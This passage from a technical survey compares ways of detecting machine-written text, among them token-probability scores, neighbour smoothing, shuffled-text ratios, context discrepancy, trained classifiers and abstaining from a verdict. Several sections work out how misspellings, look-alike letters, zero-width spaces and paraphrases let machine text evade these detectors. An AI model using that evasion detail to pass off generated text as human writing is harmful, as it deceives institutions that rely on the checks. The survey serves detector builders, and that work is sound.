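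Guo and colleagues' detector, Uncertainty, does the opposite of trimming by scoring only the 15% least probable tokens. It averages their log probabilities and adds the Rényi entropy at the same positions. A version called Uncertainty++ also compares the log probabilities with their expected values under the scoring model. On Reddit posts, Uncertainty++ had an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 when it used all the tokens. On scientific text from GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the log-likelihood score.

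The entropy term is meant to make the detector robust, because it hardly changes when an improbable token becomes even less probable. But it adds only 0.9 points to the AUROC on Reddit and reaches an AUROC of only 0.64 alone, so it couldn't keep the detector accurate if edits made the other term unreliable. Guo and colleagues tested robustness by changing the sampling settings and paraphrasing the texts. GPT-5's paraphrases lowered the AUROC of Uncertainty++ from 0.94 to 0.78. A builder who wants to use Uncertainty++ for its accuracy on clean text should first test it on misspellings and bad synonyms.

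### Calibrating each token against its neighbours

A less drastic option is to keep every token but adjust its score when that score differs from those of the tokens around it. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, built an add-on for existing detectors that does this. They motivate it with a theorem that limits how much the scores of adjacent tokens can differ in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In measurements on real text, neighbouring tokens likewise had the most similar scores, and the first tokens had the least stable ones.

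The add-on first rescales each token's score to a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the token is machine-written. It then adjusts each token towards its two neighbours, ten times by default. Leaving aside a reduced weight for neighbours within the first 20 or so tokens, and using a single strength $w$, one round is

$$\log\frac{q_t'}{1-q_t'}=\log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}+2w\,(M_t-H_t),$$

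where $q_t$ is the token's current probability of being machine-written, $M_t$ is the sum of its neighbours' probabilities, and $H_t$ is the sum of their probabilities of being human-written.

Suppose an edited word starts at 0.01, all the other tokens start at 0.80, and $w$ is 1. For the edited word, $M_t$ is 1.6 and $H_t$ is 0.4, so the first round raises it to 0.10. The next two rounds raise it to 0.27 and then 0.68, so it soon counts as machine-written. Its neighbours first fall to 0.65 and then recover. Smoothing treats an isolated unusual word in a human text the same way, so it can also erase evidence of human writing.

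A second part of the add-on measures the text as a whole. It computes the variance of the token scores after the opening, and the average size and variance of the score differences between adjacent tokens and between distant ones. For each measure, it divides the range into ten intervals, finds the one the text falls in, and looks up the share of training texts in that interval that were machine-written. It then averages these shares, multiplies the average by a fitted weight, and includes the result in the final score.

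On student essays, at a 1% false positive rate, the log-likelihood score detected 52% of machine texts without the add-on, 78% with the smoothing and 83% with both parts. DetectGPT's detection rate rose from 0.2% to 82%, and that of DNA-DetectLLM, which measures how far a text is from the scoring model's ideal wording, rose from 1.3% to 82%. The three detectors performed very differently without the add-on but almost equally with it. This suggests that the part fitted to labelled texts does much of the detecting, so the result is closer to a small trained classifier than to a repaired zero-shot detector.

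To test robustness, Wu and colleagues trained the add-on on clean text from Llama 2 and applied it to DetectRL texts with character-level edits. Their chart shows a higher AUROC than the original detectors in nearly every case. But the second part of the add-on is vulnerable to edits because it treats steady scores as a sign of machine text. Suppose the log probabilities of 100 tokens have a variance of 4. One token that falls 10 below the average adds about 1 to the variance, so edits that produce four such tokens nearly double it and make the text look more human. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could deliberately disrupt this stability.

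The add-on needs little extra computation, increasing the time to score the essays with Fast-DetectGPT from 284 seconds to 295. The need for labelled data is a bigger drawback, since the experiments used 10% of the texts for training and another 45% for choosing settings. The add-on also can't help if the original detector's scores don't separate human from machine text. In a test where human sentences replaced a quarter of each machine text, it did poorly on ChatGPT's text, which the original detectors could barely distinguish from human writing.

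### Comparing the text with a shuffled version

Luminol-AIDetect's shuffled copy keeps every edited word, so most of an edit's effect should cancel in the perplexity ratio. The detector's low miss rates under look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and synonyms seem to confirm this, but Binoculars missed fewer texts under eight of the eleven edits. If cleaning worked as well as estimated above, the average miss rates would be about 10% for Binoculars and 9% for Luminol-AIDetect.

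Look-alike letters and zero-width spaces seem to have made machine text easier to recognise. The miss rate fell from 3.1% on unedited text to 0.6% with look-alike letters and 0.2% with zero-width spaces, whereas cancellation alone would have left it near 3.1%. The detector can also use the difference between the two perplexities, which edits can increase, and in most of RAID's domains a large average difference is typical of machine text. Human texts containing the same characters might then also look machine-written, but the benchmark edits only machine texts, so it can't measure these false positives.

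La Cava and Tagarelli also report a false positive rate close to zero, but they chose one group of settings to minimise false positives and another to minimise misses, so the two rates probably don't describe the same detector. The settings chosen to minimise false positives let the detector reject a text that fits neither the human nor the machine distribution, which may also keep the false positive rate down.

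The layout of the texts raises a more serious doubt, because the detector shuffles words instead of sentences when a paragraph has only one sentence. The human texts in this version of RAID are all single paragraphs, while the machine-written news articles average almost ten paragraphs, many of them one sentence long. So for news, the detector shuffles words in many machine texts but only sentences in most human ones. The median perplexity ratio is 11.0 for machine news and 1.27 for human news. For scientific abstracts, where machine texts have far fewer paragraphs, the median is 1.29 for machine texts and 1.30 for human ones.

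Across all eight domains, the more paragraphs GPT-3's texts had, the better the ratio separated them from human texts, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Layout may not explain everything, since the ratio separated abstracts moderately well when GPT-2 was the scoring model. Inserting paragraph breaks between the sentences of machine texts also raised the miss rate to 6.8%, but if the signal came from layout, the breaks should have lowered it. A simple check would be to remove all paragraph breaks from both the human and machine texts and repeat the test. Until someone does, the results are poor evidence of how well the ratio works on text that has lost its formatting, such as text extracted from a PDF.

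Running the detector takes little compute, only two passes of a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Setting it up requires labelled texts from each domain, about 1,400 human and 1,400 machine texts for most domains in these experiments. The fit seems to work for other languages too. On news in 18 languages, the detector missed an average of 8.7% of machine texts using distributions fitted to English, while Binoculars missed 82%. Results varied widely by language, though, and the detector missed 51% of the Slovenian texts.

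### Comparing each token with a shorter context

Tang and colleagues' context perturbation discrepancy changes the context given to the scoring model, not the text itself. The model scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the previous token. The difference in log probability is the gain from the longer context. The detector subtracts the average gain expected under the model at that position, adds the results over the text and divides by their expected spread. Larger gains than expected suggest that a machine wrote the text.

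A word that is improbable given the full context tends to be improbable given only the previous token too, so part of its direct effect should cancel. Suppose a word has a log probability of −2 with the full context and −6 with the previous token alone, a gain of 4. If its replacement has −12 and −13, the gain is 1. The expected gain at that position doesn't change, so the replacement directly lowers the sum by 3, compared with 10 for the log-likelihood score.

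The next token is more vulnerable because its short context is only the edited word. When a misspelling splits into several pieces, each piece after the first also has only a fragment as its short context. This may be why the detector still catches about two thirds fewer machine texts after character deletions.

The method works better on fluent revisions. Tang and colleagues used it to distinguish human drafts edited by an AI from AI drafts that a model, tool or person had made more human-like. It reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the best other detector. On unedited text, its AUROC averaged 0.95 across three benchmarks.

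The score doesn't need a classifier trained on labelled texts, although Tang and colleagues used some labelled texts to choose the length of the short context and the threshold. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark gave a false positive rate of at most 7% on the others. The score is a promising base for a detector that has to handle revised drafts, but it needs text cleaning and protection against misspellings as much as older scores do.

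### Adding a trained classifier

Some trained classifiers withstand the typing errors that ruin token-probability scores, but they have other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to reword the prompts before GPT-J wrote the texts. The table compares how this rewording and about 18 typing errors affect the AUROC of detectors, including a DeBERTa classifier that they trained on GPT-J's news text.

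| Detector | Original texts | 18 typing errors | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| DetectGPT, ten copies, normalised | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| SimpleAI's classifier | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| DeBERTa | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Rewording the prompt didn't hurt the token-probability scores, but both classifiers fell below chance. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two approaches, though they give no results for a combination.

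The simplest combination flags a text if either detector does, but this also combines their false positives. If each wrongly flags 5% of human texts and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 9.75%. To keep the total near 5%, each detector's threshold must be set so that it wrongly flags only about 2.5%. In the running example, that lowers the share of unedited machine texts caught by the log-likelihood score from 64% to 52%, and the classifier has to make up the difference. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false positives, but then a few typing errors would prevent a flag.

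A builder could instead train a small model to weigh the two scores. Its training set should include edited texts from both humans and machines. If the set contains only unedited texts, the model will learn to give the log-likelihood score a large weight, and one extreme value may then outweigh the classifier's score.

Unlike zero-shot detectors, the classifier needs labelled texts from the relevant subjects and languages, and probably new ones as generators change. RoBERTa did well on DetectRL after training on similarly edited texts, but this is little evidence that it can handle edits missing from its training set. Combining the classifier with a zero-shot detector also doesn't help with texts that both miss, which may include a text generated from an unusual prompt and then misspelled.

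### Returning no verdict

When none of these repairs gives a reliable answer, the detector can decline to classify the text. Luminol-AIDetect has an option that sets aside any perplexity measure whose value is very unlikely for both human and machine text, and gives no verdict if no measures are left. This catches strange inputs, but it wouldn't catch the typical edited text, whose score looks ordinary. In the 120-token example, five edits put a machine text's score in the middle of the human range.

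A detector can also withhold its verdict when a few extreme tokens decide it. With five edits, the machine text's total log probability is −305, which is below the threshold of −270. Replacing the five edited tokens with typical ones at −2 each would raise the total to −255 and change the verdict to "machine", so the detector would rightly withhold its verdict. But it would also do so for an ordinary human text with a total of −300 whose five least probable tokens are at −10 each, because replacing them would raise the total to −260, also above the threshold. This rule would leave many human texts without a verdict, because their scores also depend on a few improbable words.

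It would help if the detector checked what the extreme tokens are and withheld a verdict only when they come from non-words or from words that mix alphabets. It would treat rare but correctly spelled words as normal evidence, so odd synonyms would still mislead it. People who make many typing errors would more often receive no verdict, so a university or publisher using the detector must not treat a missing verdict as suspicious.

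A simpler policy is to report either "machine" or "no finding", and never "human". Improbable edits usually move these scores towards human writing, so they can hide a machine text but rarely cause a false accusation. A "machine" result then has whatever false positive rate the builder measured for similar texts, and "no finding" means very little. Guo and colleagues likewise advise reporting uncertainty when the evidence is weak and never using a detector's output as the only evidence in a serious decision.

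Whichever rule a builder chooses, the test results should include the texts the detector declines to judge. Suppose a detector declines to judge 300 of 1,000 machine texts and flags 630 of the other 700. It catches 90% of the machine texts it judges but only 63% of all 1,000.
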